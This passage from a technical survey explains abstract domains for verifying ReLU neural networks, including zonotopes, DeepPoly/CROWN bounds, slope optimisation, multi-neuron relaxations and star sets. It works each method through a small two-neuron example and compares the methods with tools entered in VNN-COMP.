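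−λl = (1 − λ)u, which gives λ = u/(u − l).

The height is then −ul/(u − l). Writing μ for half of it, the output is

a = λz + μ + μ·e_new, with μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The first term uses the existing formula for z, so a keeps a scaled-down version of every link z had to other neurons. The new error term accounts for the approximation. At this slope the upper line runs through (l, 0) and (u, u), the two ends of the graph.

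Singh, Gehr and colleagues published this rule in 2018 as part of DeepZ, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. They chose the slope to minimise the area of the parallelogram that the strip forms over [l, u]. The parallelogram's width is fixed, so the strip with the smallest height also has the smallest area. A slope of 0 would give the box rule, with height u and no remaining link to z. They also considered minimising the volume of the whole zonotope, but found that this required too much computation, and it could not be done one neuron at a time.

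AI2 cuts the shape at z = 0 and merges the parts, which works poorly for zonotopes because the parts are generally not zonotopes. For example, cutting the diamond at z1 = 0 leaves two triangles. A triangle is not centrally symmetric, so a zonotope analysis has to enlarge it before continuing. Singh and colleagues describe cutting and merging as computationally intensive and imprecise, and the DeepZ rule avoids both steps.

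### The zonotope result on the example

Both neurons have the range [−2, 2], so λ and μ are both 0.5. The hidden layer becomes

a1 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3,

a2 = 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4,

and the output is

y = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4.

The x2 terms cancel. The remaining three terms can move y by at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 from its centre, so y lies in [−1, 3].

*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes DeepZ as first compressing each coordinate by its slope and then adding a box of errors. At the hidden layer here, the diamond shrinks to half its size, its centre moves to (0.5, 0.5), and it grows by 0.5 in each coordinate direction, becoming an octagon.

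| Shape for (a1, a2) | Area | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
| exact triangle | 2 | [0, 2] |
| box | 4 | [0, 4] |
| DeepZ zonotope | 7 | [−1, 3] |

The octagon has the largest area but a better upper bound than the box, because the partial cancellation of x2 excludes the corner (2, 2), where y would be 4. Its lower bound is worse because the strip includes negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. The strip's lower edge is 0.5·z, so it allows an output of −1 at z = −2. Because its edges are parallel, the strip cannot follow the flat part of the graph and also rise with the other part.

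Used as a template, the octagon proves y ≤ 3, which no box at this layer can, but of the two, only the box proves y ≥ 0. A verifier can run both domains and intersect their ranges, which gives [0, 3] here. For this reason, PyRAT runs boxes alongside its other domains by default. It entered the 2025 international competition for network verifiers with several zonotope domains, according to the organisers' report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

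### Using the link back to the inputs

A stored template contains only the octagon, but during a run the formulas still show which inputs could lead to an unsafe output. In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) describe a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube of error terms. The network's layers change the shadow but not the cube, except to add dimensions for new error terms. A condition on the output therefore translates into a condition on the input.

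Suppose the property is y ≤ 2.5. The range [−1, 3] does not prove it. However, y can be at most x1 + 2, so a violation needs x1 > 0.5, and the first run has already proved the property for all other inputs. In a second run with x1 in [0.5, 1], both neurons have the range [−0.5, 2], so the slope is 0.8 and μ is 0.2. This gives

y = 1.6·x1 + 0.4 + 0.2·e3 + 0.2·e4,

which is at most 2.4, and the proof is complete. Koller and colleagues repeat this narrowing automatically and combine it with splitting the input region into pieces.

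### Why a set has no best zonotope

For boxes, "the smallest box around a set" is always well defined. The intersection of two boxes is a box, so one can intersect all the boxes that contain the set. Zonotopes do not have this property, and the reachable triangle, with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), shows why. Two of the zonotopes that contain it are

- the square with a1 and a2 both in [0, 2], and
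- the parallelogram with a2 and a1 + a2 both in [0, 2].

The square and the parallelogram overlap in exactly the triangle. No best zonotope exists, because it would have to contain the triangle and lie inside both shapes. Only the triangle does that, and it is not a zonotope. Both shapes have area 4, and which is better depends on the property being proved. The square shows that a1 is never negative, which the parallelogram cannot show because it contains the point (−2, 2), but the parallelogram gives the exact range [0, 2] for y.

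The zonotope domain therefore contains a valid template for y ≤ 2. DeepZ misses it because it encloses each ReLU separately, while the bound a1 + a2 ≤ 2 depends on both neurons. A zonotope verifier can thus return "unknown" because of its transformer, even when the domain contains a shape that would prove the property.

Lemesle and colleagues note that no general algorithm turns an arbitrary set into a zonotope. One can always enclose the set in a box and convert the box to a zonotope, but this loses every relation between the coordinates. Albarghouthi observes that richer domains allow more transformers that are incomparable with one another, so designing them is partly a matter of judgment, and it is hard to predict which will work well in practice.

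### Removing generators

DeepZ adds one error term for each unstable neuron and never removes any. In the example, the number of terms grows from two to four. For an image of 784 pixels and seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, it could reach 784 + 1,400 = 2,184. Each neuron in the last hidden layer would then have 2,184 weights, whereas a box stores two numbers per neuron. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid add even more terms, because they have no linear pieces and practically every neuron needs a new one.

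Careful encoding avoids some of the growth. For max pooling, which outputs the largest value in each group, PyRAT uses the formula max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. This replaces an older formula with three ReLUs, which could add three error terms per comparison.

A verifier sometimes has to merge a zonotope's generators. The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its number of dimensions, and order reduction replaces a zonotope with a larger one of lower order. The most common method, due to Antoine Girard, keeps the longest generators and encloses the combined effect of the rest in a box. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) states that a reduction to order ρ in n dimensions keeps ρn − n generators, and the box supplies the other n.

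The octagon shows how this can lose precision. Its generators are (0.5, 0.5) from x1, (0.5, −0.5) from x2, (0.5, 0) from e3 and (0, 0.5) from e4. To reduce the number of generators from four to three, we keep one and enclose the other three in a box. The generators from x1 and x2 are equally long, so we cannot choose between them by length.

- If we keep the one from x2, the box has radius 1 for each neuron, and y still lies in [−1, 3].
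- If we keep the one from x1, the box again has radius 1 for each neuron, but y now lies in [−2, 4].

In the second case, the contributions of x2 to a1 and a2 become independent, so they no longer cancel in the sum. Boxing the generator from x1 does not widen the sum's range, because that generator pushes both neurons in the same direction.

Joseph Scott and colleagues proposed absorbing surplus generators into others. Their method keeps as many generators as there are dimensions, writes the surplus ones as combinations of those, and lengthens the kept ones enough to make up for what is removed. In the octagon, (0.5, 0) is half the generator from x1 plus half the one from x2, and (0, 0.5) is half of the first minus half of the second. Doubling the generators from x1 and x2 to (1, 1) and (1, −1) therefore covers the octagon with two generators. y stays in [−1, 3], but the range of each neuron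 widens from [−1, 2] to [−1.5, 2.5]. Boxing down to two generators would instead keep the neuron ranges and widen y to [−2, 4].

Neither method is always better, so Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, choose between them for each generator. They estimate how much boxing a generator g will increase the radius after the next affine step M by taking the sum of the entries of |M||g| and subtracting the sum of the entries of |Mg|. With the output layer of the example as M, this gives 0 for the generator from x1 and 1 for the one from x2, equal to the growth in the radius of y above. On eleven scenarios from dynamical systems, their method gave tighter results than the best single method in almost all cases and took about 10 per cent longer on average. They did not test it on neural networks. When no further step follows, they suggest setting M to the property's inequalities,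 which keeps the added error away from the boundary those inequalities define.

Another option is to box the surplus generators in rotated coordinates. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* proves that aligning the axes with the principal directions of those generators minimises an upper bound on the volume of the added box.

### Hybrid zonotopes that combine a box with a zonotope

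Two different constructions are called hybrid zonotopes. The one that Mirman and colleagues use gives each neuron a private radius, as in a box, in addition to its weights on shared error terms. The value of neuron v is

c_v + r_v·β_v + (weighted sum of the shared error terms),

where β_v lies between −1 and 1 and belongs to v alone. In the example, e3 appears only in a1 and e4 only in a2, so both can be stored as private radii of 0.5. The shape is the same octagon, but it needs only the two shared error terms it started with.

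At the next affine step, the private radii follow the box rule, which drops sign information. The analysis can prevent this by first converting the radii into shared error terms. This leaves the set unchanged and makes later layers more precise, but adds weights to carry. Conversely, the analysis can add the absolute weights of selected shared error terms to the private radii, which reduces computation but loses relations.

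Mirman and colleagues insert both operations into a network as extra "abstract layers", which change the analysis but not what the network computes. The designer can analyze a few neurons more precisely, for example those with the largest upper bounds, and treat the rest as a box. Mirman and colleagues needed this control over the amount of computation because they ran the analysis inside the training loop, to train large networks whose robustness could be proved.

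### Constrained zonotopes

The DeepZ strip includes negative outputs because a zonotope must be symmetric. A constrained zonotope removes them by adding linear inequalities on the error terms. PyRAT includes this domain, and Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, use it as well. Each unstable neuron keeps its DeepZ formula and gains two constraints,

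a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z.

Both constraints hold for every real ReLU output, so adding them is sound. They cut the strip to the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex shape containing the graph. Affine steps remain exact because they change the centre and the generators but leave the constraints unchanged.

In the example, substituting the formula for a1 turns its two constraints into

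x1 + x2 + e3 ≥ −1 and e3 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1.

The constraints for a2 are the same, with −x2 in place of x2 and e4 in place of e3. Both a1 and a2 are now at least 0, so y is too, and its lower bound improves from −1 to 0. The upper bound stays at 3 because the point x1 = 1, x2 = 0, e3 = e4 = 1 meets all four constraints and gives a1 = a2 = 1.5, although the real network outputs 1 at both neurons for this input. The constraints remove only points below the graph of each ReLU, and this point lies above it.

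[0, 3] is the range we got by intersecting the box and zonotope results. In deeper networks, though, the constraints have an advantage over intersecting ranges, which bounds each neuron separately. The constraints still apply to the error terms in later layers, so they continue to exclude combinations of values there.

With these constraints, adding up absolute values no longer gives the exact range. Finding it requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for each bound. Lemesle and colleagues avoid this with a method that produces a valid bound at every stage. Every constraint says that some expression is at least 0, so subtracting a nonnegative multiple of that expression from y cannot increase it. The minimum of what remains, computed without the constraints, is therefore a lower bound for y. In the example, subtracting p times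 both a1 and a2, with p between 0 and 1, leaves (1 − p)·y. Since the zonotope by itself gives y ≥ −1, the bound is −(1 − p). With p = 0 this is the DeepZ bound of −1, with p = 0.5 it is −0.5, and with p = 1 it is 0. PyRAT searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent and can stop at any time, because poor multipliers loosen the bound but keep it valid.

Debbas and colleagues apply constrained zonotopes to quantized networks, whose weights and neuron values are rounded to a few bits to save computation. They bound how much the quantized network's outputs can differ from the original's. For the two smallest input regions on ACAS Xu, their bounds were on average 70 to 85 per cent narrower than those of an existing method based on polyhedra. The older method gave tighter bounds on larger regions.

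Unlike ordinary zonotopes, constrained zonotopes can also be asymmetric. Koller and colleagues cite a theorem that constrained zonotopes can represent any convex polytope (a bounded polyhedron).

### Polynomial zonotopes

Another way to follow the bend more closely is to allow powers and products of error terms. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, replace the DeepZ line with the parabola

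g(z) = u(z − l)²/(u − l)²,

which starts flat at (l, 0) and ends at (u, u). For the range [−2, 2], g(z) is (z + 2)²/8. It exceeds ReLU(z) by between 0 and 0.5, so the strip is half as tall as DeepZ's. Working through the example gives

y = x1 + 0.5 + (x1² + x2²)/4 + 0.25·e3 + 0.25·e4,

and this expression ranges from −0.75 to 2.5. Both ends improve on DeepZ. The example flatters the method, however, because its ranges are symmetric about 0. Kochdumper and colleagues note that the parabola becomes less accurate when one end of the range is much further from 0 than the other.

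The squared terms let these shapes curve, so the shapes need not be convex. The number of such terms grows from layer to layer, so deep networks need repeated order reduction, and finding the exact range of a polynomial is harder than adding up weights. The domain best suits networks that contain polynomials. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes*, study networks built as analog circuits, whose weights shift with small manufacturing variations. They model each network weight as a cubic polynomial in two properties of the transistors, and a polynomial zonotope can carry both properties through every layer as shared error terms.

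### Hybrid zonotopes with binary error terms

The second construction, called a hybrid zonotope, adds error terms that can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that link them to the ordinary error terms. Each setting of the binary terms gives one constrained zonotope, so a hybrid zonotope with k binary terms is a union of up to 2^k constrained zonotopes. This union can be non-convex or even disconnected.

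Hybrid zonotopes represent the output of a ReLU network exactly, because one binary term per neuron can record whether its ReLU is on or off. According to *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025), each hidden neuron adds four continuous error terms, one binary term and three equations to the description. The example network's description has ten continuous terms, two binary terms and six equations, and it gives the reachable triangle and the range [0, 2] exactly.

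The description grows linearly with the number of neurons, even though the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Bounding y is still difficult, because the verifier must search over the settings of the binary terms. This search is a mixed-integer linear program, like those many exact verifiers solve, and Lemesle and colleagues report that the approach works only for small networks so far.

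## Polyhedra and their restricted forms

To prove y ≤ 2 in the example network, a shape at the hidden layer has to imply a1 + a2 ≤ 2. No box that contains the reachable triangle implies this inequality, and DeepZ does not find a zonotope that does. A polyhedron is defined by a finite list of linear inequalities, so the list can include this one. But on a wide layer the full list can become far too long to compute, so practical methods keep only certain inequalities and differ mainly in which ones.

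### General polyhedra

Any property of a ReLU network that can be proved with a convex set can be proved with a polyhedron. A ReLU network divides a box of inputs into finitely many pieces and acts as an affine function on each, so pre(X) is a finite union of bounded polyhedra. The convex hull of this union, the smallest convex set that contains it, is also a polyhedron. Every convex template that contains pre(X) also contains the hull, so if the template lies inside the safe set, the hull does too and is itself a proof.

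In 1978, Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced polyhedra as an abstract domain for analyzing computer programs. A verifier can use them the way AI2 uses any domain, by cutting the polyhedron at each ReLU and merging the parts. In the example, the values before the ReLU fill the diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2).

1. Apply the ReLU to z1. The half with z1 ≥ 0 stays where it is, as the triangle with corners (0, 2), (2, 0) and (0, −2). The other half collapses onto the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2), which is the left edge of that triangle, so merging adds nothing.
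2. Apply the ReLU to z2. The part with z2 ≥ 0 is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), which is the bottom edge of the new triangle, so merging again adds nothing.

The result is exactly the reachable triangle, and y lies in [0, 2].

In larger networks merging can add unreachable points, but the main obstacle is the size of the description. A computer can store a polyhedron as a list of inequalities or as a list of corners, and either list can be exponentially longer than the other. A box for 20 neurons has 40 inequalities but 2^20 corners, more than a million. The 20-dimensional version of the diamond, |z1| + … + |z20| ≤ 2, has only 40 corners but needs 2^20 inequalities, one for each choice of signs. Cutting is easy with inequalities because it adds one to the list, and merging is easy with corners because the analysis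 can pool the two lists and discard the points that are no longer corners. The analysis has to do both at every unstable neuron, so it can't avoid the long list by using only one format.

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, judged full polyhedra infeasible in practice for networks with thousands of neurons. They designed DeepPoly as a restricted form that fixes the number of inequalities in advance.

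### DeepPoly and CROWN

DeepPoly treats the input and the output of each ReLU as separate variables. In the example, the variables are x1, x2, z1, z2, a1, a2 and y, in that order. For each variable it stores

- one linear lower bound,
- one linear upper bound, and
- two numbers l and u that enclose all its values.

The linear bounds of a variable may contain only earlier variables. With n variables, the whole description has at most 2n linear inequalities, however deep the network is.

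At an affine step both linear bounds are the same expression. For z1 they are z1 ≥ x1 + x2 and z1 ≤ x1 + x2, which together make an equation. At a stable ReLU both bounds are z, or both are 0. Precision is lost only at an unstable ReLU, where the bounds are

αz ≤ a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and is also the top edge of the DeepZ strip. No other valid upper line is lower anywhere on the range, since it must pass on or above both ends. For the range [−2, 2], the bound is a ≤ z/2 + 1.

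Any line αz with a slope α from 0 to 1 stays on or below the graph, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. DeepZ has to use the same slope for its lower line as for its upper line, since the two edges of its strip are parallel, but DeepPoly can use a different one.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) had published the same scheme shortly before, as CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe the two as mathematically identical. CROWN was designed for smooth activation functions as well as ReLU. On a range of positive numbers, for example, the graph of tanh bends downwards, so the chord between its two ends is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper bound. On a range of negative numbers, the roles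 swap. When the range includes both negative and positive numbers, CROWN uses two tangents, each drawn through one end of the graph.

### Back-substitution

The linear bounds on y depend on a1 and a2, so they alone don't give a numerical range. The verifier finds the range by back-substitution, which replaces each variable with its own bounds until only the inputs remain. Finding the upper bound of y takes four steps.

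1. Start from y = a1 + a2.
2. Replace a1 and a2 by their upper lines: y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1).
3. Replace z1 by x1 + x2 and z2 by x1 − x2: y ≤ x1 + 2.
4. Insert the largest value of x1, which is 1: y ≤ 3.

The bound improves only if the verifier substitutes all the way back to the inputs before inserting ranges, because x2 cancels there. If it inserted the stored ranges of a1 and a2 after step 1, it would get y ≤ 4, as a box analysis does. Inserting the ranges of z1 and z2 after step 2 would also give 4.

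A variable with a negative coefficient needs the opposite line. To bound a1 − a2 from above, the verifier replaces a1 by its upper line and a2 by its lower line. With α = 0, this gives a1 − a2 ≤ z1/2 + 1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. In a deep network, the verifier first combines all the terms that contain a given variable, then chooses the line by the sign of the combined coefficient.

Comparing two outputs works the same way. Singh and colleagues' example network starts with the same two hidden neurons as the example here. A second hidden layer computes r1 = ReLU(a1 + a2) and r2 = ReLU(a1 − a2), and the outputs are o1 = r1 + r2 + 1 and o2 = r2. DeepPoly computes the ranges [1, 5.5] for o1 and [0, 2] for o2. These overlap, so they don't prove that o1 > o2. But r2 cancels in the difference o1 − o2, leaving r1 + 1. Since r1 lies in [0, 3], the difference is at least 1, which proves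 that o1 > o2.

The lines for an unstable neuron depend on its input range, from l to u, so the verifier must compute that range before drawing them. It therefore moves forward one layer at a time and runs a separate back-substitution for every neuron. Singh and colleagues point out two ways to save time, both of which loosen the bounds. The verifier can stop each substitution at some earlier layer and insert the stored ranges there, or carry out the full substitution for only some neurons.

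The inequalities that DeepPoly keeps link each layer to the one before, so they form a template only after projection onto layer k. For the hidden layer of the example, with α = 0, the projection is the pentagon

0 ≤ a1 ≤ 2, 0 ≤ a2 ≤ 2, a1 + a2 ≤ 3.

The pentagon contains the reachable triangle and is enough to prove both y ≤ 3 and y ≥ 0. To run the suffix from it, the verifier would stop back-substitution at a1 and a2 and maximise a linear expression over the pentagon. This is easy with five corners, but in a wide layer it takes an optimisation solver. Over a box, the verifier can find the maximum using the signs of the coefficients. Storing only the pentagon's bounding box restores this fast calculation but raises the upper bound on y back to 4.

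### Choosing the lower slope

Singh and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both choose α by area. The area between the ReLU graph and the line αz is

α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2,

where the first term comes from the negative part of the range and the second from the positive part. This expression is linear in α, so an extreme slope always attains the minimum. If u is smaller than −l, the best slope is 0. If u is larger, it is 1.

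In the example, both ranges are [−2, 2], so all slopes give the same area. DeepPoly's rule resolves the tie with slope 0, and CROWN's resolves it with slope 1. The results differ:

- With slope 0, a1 ≥ 0 and a2 ≥ 0, so y ≥ 0 and the range is [0, 3].
- With slope 1, a1 ≥ z1 and a2 ≥ z2, so y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≥ −2 and the range is [−2, 3].

The two schemes differ only in this setting, and either tool could adopt the other's rule. The difference shows the weakness of choosing by area, which measures how well a line fits one neuron. The quality of the final bound also depends on how the later layers combine the neurons.

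Sometimes a slope between 0 and 1 gives a better bound than either extreme. Suppose the output were a1 − z1/2 instead of y. (A ReLU network can pass z1 on unchanged as ReLU(z1 + 2) − 2, because z1 + 2 is never negative.) This output equals |z1|/2, so its minimum is 0. With the line a1 ≥ α·z1, the verifier finds that the output is at least (α − 1/2)·z1, whose minimum over [−2, 2] is −2·|α − 1/2|. Slopes 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −1, while slope 1/2 gives the exact minimum of 0.

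In *Fast and Complete* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues let the verifier search for good slopes. For any fixed choice of slopes, back-substitution gives a lower bound, so the bound is a function of all the slopes in the network. The verifier computes the gradient of this function, moves each slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, resets any slope that leaves the interval from 0 to 1, and repeats the back-substitution with the new slopes. This method is now called α-CROWN. In the last example, starting from slope 0, the gradient steps increase α until it reaches 1/2.

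Every slope in the interval gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time and the bound is still sound, even if the search misses the best slopes. Each step of the search requires another full backward pass. A verifier can use different slopes for different bounds, such as one set for each wrong class in a robustness proof. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) presents DeepPoly as the special case of α-CROWN with no optimisation steps and slopes of 0 or 1.

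The upper line has no such setting, so the best slopes in the example give [0, 3], the same interval that DeepPoly's rule found.

### The triangle relaxation

Instead of choosing between the two extreme lower lines, a verifier can keep both. It then describes each unstable neuron by three inequalities,

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle they enclose gives the method its name, and it is the same one that constrained zonotopes obtain through their error terms.

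Back-substitution works poorly with two lower lines because the number of bounds multiplies. In the example, a1 and a2 each have two lower lines, so their sum has four lower bounds: 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. Singh and colleagues note that, in general, an expression with p positive coefficients gets up to 2^p lower bounds. The number can multiply again at the next layer, so DeepPoly keeps only one lower line.

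Linear programming avoids the explosion because it doesn't require writing out the combinations. The verifier passes all the inequalities from all the layers to a solver, with x1, x2, z1, z2, a1 and a2 as unknowns, and the solver finds the largest and smallest possible y. In the example the range is again [0, 3]. The maximum of 3 occurs at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where z1 = z2 = 1 and a1 = a2 = 1.5, which is the same point that limits constrained zonotopes. The number of inequalities grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, but the verifier has to solve a separate program for each bound.

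The best slopes give the same bound as the linear program if both methods use the same input ranges l and u for every neuron, according to a 2019 result by Hadi Salman and colleagues that Xu and colleagues cite. The line a ≥ αz is a weighted average of the two lower lines, with weight α on a ≥ z and weight 1 − α on a ≥ 0. Optimising α therefore means finding the best way to combine the two inequalities, which a linear-programming solver also does when it proves that its answer is optimal.

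In practice, optimised slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program. The linear program needs fixed values of l and u, because treating them as unknowns would make the problem non-linear. In α-CROWN, however, these ranges also come from back-substitution, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Improving those slopes narrows the ranges of later neurons, which makes their triangles smaller. Xu and colleagues show a case in which the optimised bound starts well below the linear-programming bound but soon exceeds it. When they rebuilt the linear program with the narrower ranges, its bound was slightly better than the optimised one, so most of the gain came from the ranges. They also report that slope optimisation can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program, because it runs on graphics processors.

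### Relaxing several neurons together

None of these methods improves on y ≤ 3 in the example, and no method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex shape could. The triangle is the convex hull of the graph of one ReLU, so any convex shape that encloses the graph must contain the triangle. Baader and colleagues call this limit the single-neuron convex relaxation barrier.

At the solver's optimal point, z1 = 1 and a1 = 1.5, although the real neuron would output 1. The point (1, 1.5) lies on the upper edge of the triangle, which runs from (−2, 0) to (2, 2). It is therefore an average of two real states of the neuron, with weight 3/4 on z1 = 2 and weight 1/4 on z1 = −2. The same is true of the second neuron. Since each neuron has weight 3/4 on 2, both must be at 2 together for at least half of the weight. No input allows this, because z1 = 2 requires z2 = 0.

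A joint relaxation rules it out by enclosing both neurons at once. It starts from what the verifier knows about the pair (z1, z2), which in the example is |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. For any number z, ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, so

a1 + a2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

Adding the two separate upper lines gives the same inequality with 2 in place of 1. Back-substitution now gives y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, and the lower lines still give y ≥ 0. The range is exactly [0, 2].

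This inequality also completes the convex hull of the pair. In the four-dimensional space of z1, z2, a1 and a2, the hull consists of all points that satisfy

a1 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ z1, a2 ≥ z2 and a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

That makes five inequalities, one fewer than two separate triangles need, because the two individual upper lines follow from these five. The hull's projection onto a1 and a2 is the reachable triangle, so using the hull as a template proves y ≤ 2.

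The improvement depends on the diamond. If the verifier knew only that z1 and z2 each lie in [−2, 2], then |z1| + |z2| could be as large as 4, and the joint inequality would be no better than the sum of the separate ones. So before relaxing a group of neurons together, a verifier has to bound combinations of their inputs. Here it can bound z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 by back-substitution, which reduces them to 2·x1 and 2·x2.

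*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a framework called k-ReLU, where k is the number of ReLUs that the verifier relaxes together. Existing verifiers can add its inequalities to their own. The choice of k is a compromise between precision and computation. The hull has to cover up to 2^k combinations of on and off for each group, and the number of possible groups also grows quickly with k. A layer of 200 neurons has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, so a verifier can relax only a small selection of them.

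Further work has addressed both problems. In *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) replace exact convex hulls with approximations that are faster to compute, using a method that handles any non-linear activation function. Tang, Zheng and Liu address how to select groups in *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*. They observe that existing methods pick groups by rules of thumb, which can waste time computing hulls for groups that add nothing.

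### Star sets, hexatopes and octatopes

The inequalities can also apply to error terms instead of neurons. A star set has a centre and generators like a zonotope, but its error terms e1, …, em may have to satisfy any finite list of linear inequalities, whereas those of a zonotope range freely between −1 and 1. Every polyhedron is a star set, since the neurons themselves can serve as the error terms. Star sets are therefore exactly as expressive as general polyhedra, and their advantage is computational. An affine step is exact and, as with constrained zonotopes, leaves the list of inequalities unchanged. Cutting the shape with a linear inequality on the neurons is also exact, and is done by rewriting that inequality in terms of the error terms and adding it to the list.

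A star-set verifier can handle the ReLU in two ways. It can cut the star at z = 0 and process the two parts separately. In the example, the resulting stars together fill exactly the reachable triangle, but the number of stars can double at every unstable neuron. It can also keep a single star by adding one error term per unstable neuron and constraining it with the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation, which gives [0, 3] in the example. Both methods require solving a linear program to find the range of a neuron.

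*The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (Bak, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) studies two families of sets between zonotopes and star sets. Both restrict the inequalities on the error terms so that simpler algorithms can find the ranges.

| Shape | Inequalities allowed on the error terms | How to find a range |
|---|---|---|
| zonotope | each ei between −1 and 1 | add up absolute values |
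| hexatope | limits on differences, ei − ej ≤ b | minimum-cost flow |
| octatope | limits on sums and differences, ±ei ± ej ≤ b | minimum-cost flow with two variables per error term |
| star set | any linear inequalities | linear program |

All four allow limits on a single error term. A hexatope can express such a limit as a bound on the difference between that term and an extra term that is always 0.

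In the example, the error terms before the ReLU are the inputs x1 and x2, with z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. If the verifier cuts the diamond and keeps the half with z2 ≥ 0, the condition is x2 − x1 ≤ 0. This limits a difference, so a hexatope represents the half exactly. The half with z1 ≥ 0 requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0, a limit on a sum, which an octatope can store but a hexatope can't. The tightest limits on x1, x2 and x1 − x2 are the same over that half as over the whole diamond, so the hexatope remains the whole diamond. Neither cut shrinks a zonotope with these generators.

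In deeper layers, a cut usually involves many error terms with unequal coefficients, and then an octatope can't store it exactly either. Bak and colleagues enclose the result by computing the largest value of each of the four combinations ±ei ± ej after the cut, for every pair of error terms. They prove that these limits give the tightest enclosure of this kind for the allowed error terms. A tightest one exists because combining two lists of such limits gives another list of the same kind, much as the intersection of two boxes is a box. But each limit requires its own linear program, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of error terms.

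Both families are attractive because finding a range over them reduces to minimum-cost flow, the problem of shipping goods through a network of channels as cheaply as possible. For a hexatope, each error term becomes a junction and each limit ei − ej ≤ b becomes a channel with cost b. The coefficients of the quantity to be bounded determine how much each junction supplies or receives. An octatope reduces to the same problem after one writes each error term as half the difference of two new variables.

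Minimum-cost flow has strongly polynomial algorithms, whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Nobody knew of such an algorithm for general linear programs when Bak and colleagues wrote. Even so, Bak and colleagues had not achieved an overall speedup, partly because they had to solve extra linear programs after each cut and commercial linear-programming solvers are well optimised.

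Octatopes are meant to supplement star sets, not replace them. The verifier carries an octatope alongside each star set and checks it first. If the octatope already shows that a neuron is stable, the verifier can skip the linear program for that neuron.

### Which forms current verifiers use

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces descriptions of 13 tools written by their developers. Most of the descriptions specify which shapes the tool propagates. The rankings below are from the competition's main track.

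| Shapes | Tools, with their places |
|---|---|
| linear bounds in the style of CROWN | α,β-CROWN (1), Bright (7), SuperSimple (9) |
| zonotopes | PyRAT (3), CORA (6) |
| star sets, with simpler shapes in support | NNV (5), n2v (8), nnenum (11) |
| several of these together | Vibecheck (2) |
| boxes | Agate (13) |

The ranking is only weak evidence about the shapes, because the tools also differ in how they search for counterexamples, split the problem into cases and use graphics processors. Agate scored 0 largely because of a late software bug. Still, both leading tools optimise the slopes of their ReLU bounds. The runner-up, Vibecheck, also uses zonotopes and star sets.

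α,β-CROWN starts with the method described above. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it computes one linear lower bound over the whole input box and checks whether the minimum of that bound proves the property. If not, it splits the problem and tries again on each part. The β in the name refers to multipliers that carry the conditions from a split, such as z ≥ 0, into back-substitution. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the verifier optimises these multipliers together with the slopes. It therefore needs no linear program for each part and can bound thousands of parts at once.

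Tools still use star sets to compute exact reachable sets, as NNV does when its faster approximations fail. NNV also uses zonotopes before solving linear programs, the role Bak and colleagues proposed for octatopes. Hexatopes and octatopes appear in none of the 13 descriptions, though Bak is on the nnenum and Vibecheck teams.

The descriptions don't mention k-ReLU or PRIMA either, but α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten a relaxation without excluding any real behaviour of the network. A cutting plane can involve several neurons at once, such as a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1 in the example. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also use an exact solver, starting from the ranges from α-CROWN.

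## Expressiveness, precision and cost compared

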